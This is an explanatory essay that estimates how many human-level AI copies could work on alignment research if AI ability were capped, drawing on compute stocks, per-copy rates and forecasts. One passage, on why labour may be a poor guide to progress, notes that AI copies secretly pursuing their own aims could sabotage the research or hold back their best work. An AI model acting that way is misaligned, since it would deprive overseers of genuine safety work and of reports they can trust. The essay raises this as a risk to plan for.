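# How Many AI Alignment Researchers Could Run if AI Were Held at Human Level

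## What is being counted and the formula for counting it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than the people in charge of them. Under some plans for advanced AI, once AI could do this research itself, governments or companies would hold it at roughly the ability of skilled people for some years. They would run a large number of copies and put many of them to work on alignment before anyone built anything stronger. The number of AI researchers this would provide depends mainly on computing power, and a short formula gives an estimate.

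The limit in such plans is a human-level capability cap, which stops AI systems from becoming much more capable than skilled people but does not in itself restrict how many copies run or how fast. A copy is one running instance of an AI model, working on its own tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes stricter limits that would also cap the computation used to train a system and the speed at which it runs, since digital systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people.

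Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that making superintelligence (AI far more able than any person) safe may take a great deal of difficult work at short notice, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. He therefore proposes an intermediate goal: AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He reasons that this can be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which would itself meet the goal, and thinks it is probably much easier. A looser version of the idea appears in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, which raises the possibility that deliberately limited AI could research how to be safe without the limits.

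The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* works the proposal out in far more detail. The forecasting group, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, offers the 2026 scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China jointly delay it to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who had a part in the project, describes a joint regulatory regime with China as its linchpin. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the agreement would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions, meaning runaway progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The halt comes in the mid-2030s, at a level Kokotajlo calls "top-expert-dominating AI". Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing the same interview with him, describe systems that resemble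 human experts but are cheaper and faster, with a population that doubles once or twice a year.

### Five ways ability could stay flat

Even without a treaty, AI could stay near human ability for years if progress stalls. Current methods may stop producing gains at about human performance, because of a limit in the architecture or something more general about machine intelligence, and the last few per cent of generality may be the hardest to achieve. During such a plateau, companies would keep buying chips and making the existing model run more efficiently, so the number of copies would grow while each copy's ability stayed the same.

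In *AI 2040*, a government pause holds AI at human level. Human-level AI could plausibly trigger a pause by alarming politicians who had not worried about weaker systems. The effect on the number of copies would depend on the pause's terms. A ban on large training runs would let companies use their training chips to run more copies, while a freeze on new data centres would keep the number of copies roughly where it started.

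AI ability could also stall because the supply of chips collapses. The semiconductor industry depends on a few fragile supply chains, and a war over Taiwan would break some of them. AI might then stay at human level for years while manufacturers rebuilt, and the copies would have to share the chips made before the collapse. This is the worst case for running a large AI workforce.

Abstention means that AI companies hold back voluntarily. Several have published frameworks under which they would delay development or deployment if a model reached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, and that company can rewrite it. Computing power would keep growing, but competitors would also be catching up with the abstaining company.

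Finally, the next model may take a long time to prepare. A future training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take months, and the experiments before it could take months more. This wait is probably the shortest of these periods and the least useful for alignment, because the chips that might run copies are being used to train the next model.

None of these routes stops the human-level model from spreading. Thieves could take it, rival companies could reach the same level, and a company whose copies can do professional work could use the income to rent more of the world's computing power. But long contracts already cover much of the rentable supply, and a government worried about theft might confine the model to hardware it controls. Anyone making an estimate therefore has to state whose computing power it includes, because one company's chips could run far fewer copies than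 the whole world's.

### Why the number of copies matters more under a cap

Without a cap on AI ability, better models can make up for a shortage of researchers, because a few copies of a new model may finish work that many copies of earlier models could not. Once a cap stops ability from rising, additional alignment work has to come from more copies, faster copies, longer hours or more years.

The size of the AI workforce also determines how much research would depend on people while the cap is in place. AI research now employs between several thousand and several tens of thousands of people. If the available chips could run only a few hundred copies, people would still do most of the research, and the cap would mainly help by giving them more time. If the chips could run as many alignment researchers as the whole field of AI now employs, the number of human researchers would no longer determine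 how fast the research progressed.

AI that is no better than a very able person still has large advantages of scale. The forum post *An attempt to steelman OpenAI's alignment plan* lists rapid copying, many times human speed, and no need for sleep or susceptibility to boredom. The growth that Rodriguez and Cox describe shows the effect of copying alone. A population that doubles every year is 32 times larger after five years, and one that doubles twice a year is about a thousand times larger. Semafor reported the proposal in July 2026 as a temporary pause of frontier AI research, which is a fair description of ability but misleading about labour, since labour can keep growing through copying. Replying to a reader's comment on *AI 2040*, one of its authors described the hope for alignment as "a huge amount of time with ~human level AIs", with many people having access to them for years.

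### The units

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, using enormous amounts of data. A common length for a large training run is 100 days. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, which is what every working copy does. The same chips can usually do both, so a company that has just trained a model already has the hardware to run many copies of it.

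The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by outside estimates. Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A model of the standard design needs roughly two FLOP per parameter to produce one token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needed about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

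Computing power is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Companies own several generations of chips, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision common in AI work, and a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. In practice, chips run models at only part of their theoretical speed.

AI workers are harder to count than chips. An AI system might run as thousands of separate agents, or as one large system that spreads over many computers and does the work of a whole firm. In the second case, the number of "AIs" would mean little. The more useful unit is the researcher-equivalent, the amount of AI labour that does as much research as one skilled human researcher working ordinary hours. A researcher-year is one researcher-equivalent working for a year.

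The number of copies, their speed and the hours they run all contribute to that labour, and it is easy to count some of it twice. A copy running at ten times human speed does ten researchers' work in a working day, but it also uses roughly ten times the computing power, because it produces ten times as many tokens. Ten copies at human speed would do the same work on the same chips. Running copies faster finishes a long chain of dependent steps sooner, which can matter a great deal, but it does not increase the total labour from a given stock of chips. Dividing the available computing power by what one copy needs at human speed, and then multiplying by ten because the copies run ten times as fast, therefore overstates the labour tenfold.

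Copies gain from working longer hours than people. A person works perhaps 8 hours a day, while a copy can work all 24, which gives a factor of 3. Including weekends, the factor is 4.2 (168 hours a week against 40). Some of this gain will be lost, because copies also have to wait for experiments to finish and for people to answer questions.

### The formula and a worked example

The estimate needs four quantities:

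- *C* is the computing power available, in H100-equivalents.
- *a* is the research automation share, the fraction of a company's computing power that it spends on running AI researchers inside the company.
- *s* is the alignment share, the fraction of that internal AI research labour that works on alignment.
- *r* is the per-copy rate, the computing power needed to run one copy at human working speed.

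In words, the number of researcher-equivalents working on alignment is the computing power, times the share used to run AI researchers, times the alignment share, divided by the per-copy rate. In symbols:

*R* = *C* × *a* × *s* ÷ *r*

The formula counts each copy as working one person's ordinary hours, which is deliberately cautious. Including nights and weekends would multiply *R* by 3 or 4.

The per-copy rate has to account for how many tokens a model needs to do the same work as a person. If a model must write ten times as many tokens as a person would think to reach the same result, its per-copy rate is ten times higher and the same chips support a tenth as many researchers. Published values for this rate differ by orders of magnitude. "Human level" is also an average over abilities that are likely to be uneven. A system might write code far better than most researchers but choose research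 questions worse than most, and a single per-copy rate doesn't capture that difference.

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a company has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and uses 20 per cent of them, or 200,000, to run AI researchers. If 10 per cent of the AI research labour goes to alignment, alignment gets 20,000 H100-equivalents. If one copy at human working speed needs 2 H100-equivalents, the company can run 10,000 researcher-equivalents on alignment, or about 42,000 counting nights and weekends.

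The formula multiplies and divides four quantities, so errors in them compound. If each quantity could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, and all the errors pushed the result the same way, the true figure would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times higher or lower than the estimate of about 10,000. That gives a range from about 120 to 810,000. Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical combined error is nearer a factor of 9, which gives a range from about 1,100 to 90,000. Most of the effort in a careful estimate therefore goes into narrowing the uncertainty in the inputs.

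Multiplying the workforce by the length of the cap gives researcher-years. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks plans by the political will they require. Strong international cooperation allows about ten years, a lead secured by the US government allows one to three years, and a leading company that uses its own lead for safety gets two to nine months. With a steady workforce of 10,000, those periods come to 100,000, 10,000 to 30,000, and roughly 1,700 to 7,500 researcher-years. Where political will is weakest, Greenblatt expects a small internal team with limited computing power, so the share for alignment shrinks along with the time.

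The formula measures labour, and Carlsmith gives several reasons why that could be a poor guide to how much research gets done. Much alignment work is empirical, and people can check it by experiment, as they do in biology or physics. Some of it is conceptual, such as theories of agency or overall arguments that a system is safe. People can check this work only by thinking and arguing, and they have a poor record of settling disagreements that way. Copies working on such questions could produce a great deal that looks good but is wrong. If the systems were secretly pursuing aims of their own, they could sabotage the research or hold back their best work. Experiments can also need large amounts of computing power, especially when researchers compare different ways of training a model from the start, and the formula sets none aside for them.

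## How much computing power is available to run copies

The first quantity in the formula, *C*, depends on whose chips one counts. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that OpenAI ended 2024 with one large cluster of about 100,000 H100s and used about 460,000 H100-equivalents in all, while the whole world had about 8.5 million. The largest figure is 85 times the smallest, so the choice of which chips to count can change the final answer as much as any other input.

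### The training cluster, the developer's fleet or a country's chips

The smallest stock is the cluster that trained the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, notes that companies commonly train their most advanced models on tens of thousands of GPUs, chips such as the H100. Loading a finished model to answer requests takes only a few dozen GPUs, and one loaded model can run many copies at once.

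Dividing the size of the training run by its length in seconds gives the cluster's speed. For GPT-4, and a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds), that is

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

This figure measures work the chips did, so it already reflects their inefficiency during training. If chips reach 40 per cent of their theoretical speed in training, as Dean assumes, it corresponds to about 5,800 H100-equivalents. Running a model usually uses chips less efficiently than training does. At 10 per cent of theoretical speed, the same cluster would do about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s of useful work, so using the training figure would overestimate the computing power available to run copies by a factor of four.

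The length of training runs has stayed fairly stable. Developers rarely train for more than 180 days, because the chips and methods would be out of date by the end, so a larger run generally requires a larger cluster. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days would require 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s.

The training cluster is the right amount of computing power to count if a government confines the model to one secure site, or if someone wants a lower bound that is hard to dispute. In most other cases it gives too low an estimate, because a company also has chips for experiments, customers and training other models.

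A company that used its own lead for safety work, as in one of the plans Greenblatt describes, could stop training and experiments and run copies on its whole fleet without buying more chips. It may not be able to redirect every chip that runs its models, though. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the chips Microsoft used in 2025 to sell access to OpenAI's models could add up to about 25 per cent to OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI probably could not have moved those chips to research, so they should be left out when estimating how many alignment researchers it could run.

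Under a treaty such as the one in *AI 2040*, where governments could decide how companies use their hardware, the relevant total is all the AI chips in a country or the world. The same is true if the model leaks, or if the cap lasts long enough for every serious developer to reach human level. If two or three developers have similar models, the relevant total is their combined chips. A national total is an upper bound, because companies use many of those chips to choose advertisements or recommend videos and would want to keep doing so.

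### Would human-level AI take over most of the world's chips?

People who have tried to estimate the first population of human-level AI disagree about how long to count only the chips in the developer's fleet. Some argue that this period would be short, because a company whose copies could do any remote job would earn more from an hour of chip time than anyone else, and so could outbid every other customer of the cloud providers. If two companies had such models, they would bid against each other, and the chips would run human-level AI whichever of them won. On this view, the developer's fleet is the right number to use for a few months at most, and if AI were held at human level for longer, the estimate should include most of the world's chips.

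Those who favour the smaller stock reply that other things would slow the spread besides long contracts and the fear of theft. The company's customers would need time to decide to spend money on AI labour, so the profits would not arrive all at once, and rival developers would compete for the same hardware.

The chip market in 2026 shows some of each effect. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the company then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30 per cent. A company with fast-growing revenue was therefore already renting chips from a rival, even though its AI could not yet replace skilled people in all kinds of work.

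Long contracts are also easy to find. Dina (2026) reported in November, in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, that OpenAI had leased 457 megawatts of AMD chips from the cloud company TensorWave for six years. That is about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, and newer chips should give more. But some long contracts can be ended early. *SpaceX*, a market commentary by Heffernan, describes a lease of about 110,000 GPUs to Google that runs to 2029 but lets either side leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

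In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two leading companies start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Their computing power quadruples every year while the world's total triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. Human-level AI would presumably speed this up, but data centres, contracts and customers would still limit growth. For a cap of less than a year, the developer's fleet seems the better estimate of the computing power available. For a cap of several years, the stock should grow towards the national total, unless the terms of the cap prevent companies from renting more.

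### The running example: OpenAI in autumn 2025

OpenAI's fleet in autumn 2025 is a useful example because enough has been reported about it to estimate daily output from the number of chips. In an estimate of how many "digital workers" the company could deploy, Epoch AI put the fleet at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 800,000 to 1.4 million. About 44 per cent, or 480,000, went to inference, and the rest went to training and experiments.

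With the 8-bit numbers that companies now commonly use to run models, an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, twice its speed with 16-bit numbers. At the 8-bit speed, 480,000 of them could in theory do 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a day. Epoch AI's estimate of the useful work is about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, roughly an eighth of that, because it assumed a utilisation between 5 and 30 per cent. The ends of that range give about 4 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁵. (Epoch AI also assumed that newer chips use 4-bit numbers, which raises the theoretical ceiling and would make the fraction somewhat smaller.)

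Dividing by the number of chips and the seconds in a day gives about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of useful work for each H100-equivalent. If OpenAI had stopped all training and experiments and used every chip to run models, it would have done about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP per day.

Epoch AI checked the result against usage. From the number of ChatGPT messages and assumptions about their length, it estimated that GPT-5 generated around 20 trillion tokens a day, which falls within the 10 to 100 trillion that the hardware estimate implies. The two methods have little in common, so their agreement is mildly reassuring about the order of magnitude.

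### Why utilisation is low

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch all the model's active parameters from memory and do about two operations with each. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can read its memory, therefore matters as much as how fast it can calculate.

An H100 reads about 3.6 terabytes a second from memory, according to Dean. If each parameter takes one byte, the chip can fetch 3.6 × 10¹² parameters a second and do about 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s with them. That is less than 0.4 per cent of its 8-bit speed, whatever the model's size, and the part of the chip that calculates is idle the rest of the time.

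Companies recover much of the loss through batching, in which the chip fetches the parameters once and uses them for many requests. With 32 requests in a batch, the same arithmetic gives about 12 per cent. Batch size is limited because each request needs its own store of intermediate results for all the text so far, called the KV cache, which the chip must read again for every new token. In Dean's example, a model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, runs on a large future chip. The parameters take up 5 terabytes, and the caches of 440 copies, each working with 20,000 tokens of text, take up another 11 terabytes. More than two-thirds of what the chip reads at each step is then cache.

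Customers also send requests at irregular times and expect prompt replies, so a company often can't wait for a full batch. Dean assumed 10 per cent utilisation for this reason. Epoch AI based its wider range partly on its own estimates for Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, two models that anyone can download. Reading a document is more efficient than writing one because the chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together.

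AI researchers inside a company might use chips better than customers do, because they would have work day and night and few would need an instant reply. But they would also carry long records of code, papers and results, which make the caches larger. It isn't clear which effect would be larger, so the range of 5 to 30 per cent seems reasonable for them too.

Counting chips by their arithmetic can therefore mislead. Nvidia's B200 does 2.5 times as much arithmetic as its predecessor, the H100, but has only 2.2 times the memory bandwidth. Dean expected leading companies to have chips designed for inference by 2027, with twice as much bandwidth for the same arithmetic. When the copies are writing, a million H100-equivalents of such chips, counted by FLOP, would do the work of two million H100s.

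### Company and world stocks in the latest figures

The most recent consistent figures for companies are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026).

| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
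| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The figure for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's researchers divided that power among Nvidia's chip generations in proportion to sales, because a megawatt of H100 servers gives about 690 H100-equivalents, while a megawatt of the newer GB200 servers gives about 1,200. As a check, they also made an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The increase since autumn also roughly matches OpenAI's growth rate. Its computing power has been quadrupling every year, and three or four months at that rate takes 1.1 million to between 1.6 and 1.7 million.

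An AI laboratory can have far fewer chips available than its parent company owns. Google had bought about 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Google DeepMind had about 46 per cent of those, or 1.6 million, and the rest served Google's cloud customers and its other products.

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. The five developers in the table together used about 6 million. The world's running stock was about 9 times the size of OpenAI's fleet.

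Ownership of this computing power is very uneven between countries. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent. That is about 1 million H100-equivalents, fewer than Anthropic used. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Dean tried to allow for both and put China's share of use at about 14 per cent in late 2024. On either figure, the Chinese side could run far fewer copies than the American side under a joint cap.

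Newer data are incomplete. Heffernan cites a SpaceX filing that lists 1.4 gigawatts of AI computing capacity on 30 June 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier. SpaceX leases much of this capacity to Anthropic and Google, so adding up company totals for 2026 could count those chips twice.

### Whether the *AI 2027* projection is on track

Dean projected in April 2025 that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, and that the leading company would use 15 to 20 million of them. The world projection assumed that chip performance per area of silicon would grow about 1.35 times a year, and that the chip area manufactured would grow about 1.65 times a year. Together these multiply the stock by about 2.25 a year. Dean expected the packaging that joins processors to memory, and the supply of fast memory, to limit production, since AI chips used only a small part of the advanced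 silicon production lines. The leading company's use would grow 3.4 times a year as its share of the world total rose.

| | Dean's projection | Epoch AI's figures in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, about 16 million running |
| Leading company, average over 2025 | 1 million | OpenAI grew from 0.4 to 1.7 million |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | 40 to 60 million sold, if the stock grows two- to threefold |
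| Leading company, average over 2026 | 4 million | About 4 million, if OpenAI quadruples again |
| Leading company's power, end of 2027 | About 10 gigawatts | OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts |

So far the projection is on track for both the world and the leading company. The world stock, which stood at 20 million sold at the end of 2025, has to grow about 2.24-fold a year to reach 100 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI expects the stock to roughly triple in 2026, as it did in 2025, but says growth could be closer to twofold. If the stock does triple, it needs to grow only 1.7-fold in 2027. Spending is ahead of the projection. Dean projected that $600 billion would go into AI data centres in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the annual rate to approach $1 trillion during the year. It also warns that such growth is not guaranteed after 2026.

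The figure for the leading company, OpenAI, is less certain. If "low double-digit" means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI would have about 11 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of its 2025 fleet, and about 14.5 million if every chip were as efficient as a GB200. Reaching 15 million would take slightly more efficient chips, which Nvidia's next generation should provide, and reaching 20 million would take a fleet made up mostly of those next-generation chips.

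## How many copies that computing power can run

The formula divides computing power by the per-copy rate, *r*, to get the number of copies. Researchers have estimated this rate from the computing power of the human brain, from the speed at which people think in words, and from the number of tokens a model uses to finish a task. On the chips that OpenAI used to run its models in autumn 2025, the brain estimate gives about 116,000 copies, and the thinking-speed estimate gives about 26 million.

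Those chips, about 480,000 H100-equivalents, did roughly 10²⁵ FLOP of useful work a day. Epoch AI's median estimate of their output, which combines its hardware and usage estimates, was about 19 trillion tokens a day. The hardware estimate assumed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, a little over 30 trillion a day, so the order of magnitude looks right. At 19 trillion tokens a day, one H100-equivalent produces about 460 tokens a second, and each token takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

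### The brain estimate

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. A copy running at that rate uses 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so the fleet could run

10²⁵ ÷ (8.64 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 116,000 copies.

Each copy needs about 4 H100-equivalents. Because the copies run around the clock, together they would do the work of about 350,000 people.

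Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate. He gave most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do, and found estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. A crude version of this calculation multiplies about 10¹⁴ synapses (the connections between neurons) by about one signal a second each, which gives about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Some people who have studied the question prefer this figure, which is near the low end of his range.

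He also took the computing power that artificial systems use to approximate parts of the brain, such as the retina and the visual cortex, and scaled it up to the whole brain. He trusted this method less, because it isn't clear exactly what the visual cortex does or how closely the rest of the brain resembles the retina. For an upper limit, he combined the brain's energy budget with Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase information. He discussed the brain's internal communication only briefly and did not vet the estimates based on it. Overall, he thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

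The number of copies is therefore just as uncertain. If each copy needs 10¹³ FLOP/s, the fleet could run 11.6 million copies. At 10¹⁷ it could run about 1,160, and at 10²¹ it could not run even one.

Carlsmith's estimate could be too high or too low. It is an amount of computing power that would probably be enough to match people, and methods unlike the brain's might need less. But he also assumed that the computer had all the memory and bandwidth it needed, and chips running language models usually don't. He is not a neuroscientist, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

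Carlsmith's figure is also hard to apply to copies of a language model, because the computing power needed to run a model depends on its size and on how many tokens it writes. At human thinking speed, GPT-5 would use about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than 1/200 of Carlsmith's figure. That does not show that GPT-5 thinks more efficiently than a person, since one of its tokens may do much less than a comparable piece of human thought.

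### Thinking speed

The second estimate therefore starts from tokens. People think much more than they speak or write, so Epoch AI rejected speaking and writing speeds as too low and used a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 507 tokens a minute, or roughly 240,000 in an eight-hour day. Dividing the fleet's output by this gives

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers.

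Epoch AI calls these "digital workers", and each one does as much as a person does in an eight-hour day. The chips run day and night, so about 26 million copies would be running at any moment, each doing the daily work of three people. The 80 million figure already includes night work, so multiplying it by three would count that work twice. A copy at this speed needs about 0.018 H100-equivalents, so one H100-equivalent could run more than 50 copies.

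Average human typing speed, about 52 words a minute, would give 570 million workers. Average reading speed, about 238 words a minute, would give 125 million, and a deliberately generous 10 words a second would give 50 million. A slower assumed speed gives a higher count because each worker accounts for fewer tokens. These counts differ by a factor of about 11, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

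A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats one of the model's tokens as worth one token of human thought. Epoch AI pointed out that the ratio varies by task. GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person's thoughts would take up when it translates a document, but many more when it fixes a piece of software.

### Tokens per finished task

One way to avoid comparing tokens with thoughts is to count the tokens a model uses to finish a job that takes a person a known amount of time. Epoch AI did this with software tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a human programmer about an hour, as finding the fault in a program might. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the fleet's 19 trillion tokens would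 do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

A person thinking at 380 words a minute goes through about 30,000 tokens an hour. GPT-5 therefore used 3 to 33 times as many tokens on these tasks as a person would. A copy doing such work at human speed needs 0.06 to 0.6 H100-equivalents.

The figure counts all attempts, including failed ones. If a model succeeds half the time, it needs two attempts on average for each finished task, and the count falls to between 1.2 and 12 million. This lower count still assumes that someone can tell the successes from the failures, which is much harder for conceptual work than for software.

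A rate measured on one-hour tasks may also be wrong for longer ones. METR's (2026) review of ways to measure AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) describes how scores on a task rise with the money, tokens or time used, with separate curves for agents and people. The ratio of what a person needs to what an agent needs to reach a given score is the same at every score only if stretching one curve along the resource axis produces the other.

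On most tasks today, agents do better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones, because agents' scores level off sooner. If the same is true of research, eight one-hour tasks are a poor guide to a day's work on one hard problem, and a worse guide to a month's work. The estimate of 2.4 to 24 million would then be too high for long projects.

If the agent's curve levels off below the quality the job requires, extra tokens will not help, so no rate exists and the number of workers for that job is zero, however many chips there are. METR also gives reasons to think that new models often reach scores that older ones could barely have reached at any expense. The first human-level model may therefore need fewer tokens than GPT-5 on the tasks GPT-5 could already do. The hardest tasks have no GPT-5 rate for comparison.

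### Epoch AI's combined estimate

Epoch AI combined the thinking-speed and task-based figures because it was unsure how many human tokens one GPT-5 token is worth. Its median estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent range of 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the midpoint of the task-based range on a logarithmic scale, about 7.5 million. The top of the 90 per cent range is about 750 times the bottom, so the estimate gives only a rough idea of scale.

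Epoch AI also stressed that the figure of seven million digital workers applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could already do, so they could not have replaced that many employees. This limit would matter less once AI reached human level, but the computing power needed to run each copy would probably have changed by then too.

The different rates give the following results on the same fleet.

| Basis for the per-copy rate | H100-equivalents per copy | Copies running at once | Workers, counting an eight-hour day each |
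|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 4.1 | 116,000 | 350,000 |
| 1 million tokens per human hour | 0.6 | 800,000 | 2.4 million |
| Epoch AI's median | 0.2 | 2.3 million | 7 million |
| 100,000 tokens per human hour | 0.06 | 8 million | 24 million |
| Thinking speed, 380 words a minute | 0.018 | 26 million | 80 million |

The column of copies matches the basic formula, which gives each copy only one person's hours. The last column includes the nights.

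Epoch AI compared its estimate of 7 million workers with the brain method's, which it rounded to 100,000 and described as about 500 times smaller. The gap is much smaller than that, since 7 million is 70 times 100,000 and about 60 times the more exact 116,000. Part of the remaining gap comes from counting hours differently, because the 116,000 copies run around the clock and the 7 million workers work eight hours a day. Counted in eight-hour days, the brain method gives 350,000 workers, which is 20 times smaller than Epoch AI's estimate and close to the bottom of its range.

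### When human-level work takes long reasoning

GPT-5 and other reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and they often do better when they write more. A model might therefore need far more tokens to match a skilled researcher than it would take to write down the researcher's own thoughts. If it needs ten times as many, the same chips can support only a tenth as many workers.

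With *m* for the number of tokens the model needs for each token of human thought, the number of workers is

workers = tokens per day ÷ (240,000 × *m*).

| Tokens needed per token of human thought (*m*) | H100-equivalents per copy | Workers on the same fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 80 million |
| 10 | 0.18 | 8 million |
| 100 | 1.8 | 800,000 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 80,000 |
| 10,000 | 180 | 8,000 |

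Epoch AI's median gives a multiplier of about 11. The worked example's illustrative rate of 2 H100-equivalents per copy gives about 110, which is a cautious assumption for programming but perhaps not for harder research. The brain estimate gives about 225.

The tenfold correction for long reasoning applies to the thinking-speed rate. The rate for finished tasks already includes long reasoning for METR's tasks, because it counts everything the model wrote on the way to an answer. Multiplying that rate by ten would count the same tokens twice, unless the new work is harder than the tasks used to estimate the rate.

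It is also easy to apply the correction backwards. Some people use capability per token, which is 1 ÷ *m*, so a model that needs 100 tokens to do the work of one has a capability per token of 0.01. The number of workers should be multiplied by this figure. Putting it in the denominator with the per-copy rate raises the number of workers when it should fall. For this fleet, a capability per token of 0.01 gives about 800,000 workers, but the reversed formula gives 8 billion, roughly the population of the world. At least one published estimate of the first population of human-level AI prints the reversed formula, although the numbers in its results table fall as they should.

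The multiplier would vary between tasks, because a well-designed system would use few tokens on easy questions and many on hard ones. Suppose nine tenths of a researcher's work needs no more tokens than human thought, and the remaining tenth needs 100 times as many. The average multiplier is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, and the fleet supports about 7 million workers. Because the hard tenth uses more than 90 per cent of the tokens, the number of workers depends mostly on how many tokens the hardest work needs, and there is less evidence about that than about the rest of the job.

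If the first human-level model used ten times as many parameters per token as GPT-5, every count in the table would fall tenfold again. So far, developers have found enough savings to offset much of the growth in model size. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed as many FLOP per token as the middle of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, a far more capable model. Whether such savings will continue up to human level is uncertain.

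### Why the first human-level copies may be few and expensive

For several years, most estimates of how many human-level AIs could run started from the chips used in training, which could afterwards run an enormous number of copies. The philosopher Toby Ord questioned this in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He argued that if developers improve models by using more computing power on each answer instead of on training, they can run fewer copies on release day. If each task takes a hundred times as much computing power, the new model can do only 1 per cent as many tasks at once. GovAI's technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* contains the same argument.

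Ord also argued that, on earlier trends, the first human-level systems would have cost much less than people, and the profits could have paid for more copies. But every tenfold increase in the computing power used per task could raise the cost of running them by up to ten times, so there might be a period when human-level AI costs more than the people it could replace. He saw an advantage in this, because researchers could study such systems for safety and show them to governments before they transformed the economy. Ord later argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the recent progress has come from using more computing power per task.

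Tom Davidson, who models how quickly AI could speed up its own development, reached a similar view. A company with a very large stock of chips could get AI to do every task a person can do by using a huge amount of computing power on each one, well before it found a way to do them with much less. The AI workforce would then start out smaller than the human one and overtake it as the computing power needed per task fell.

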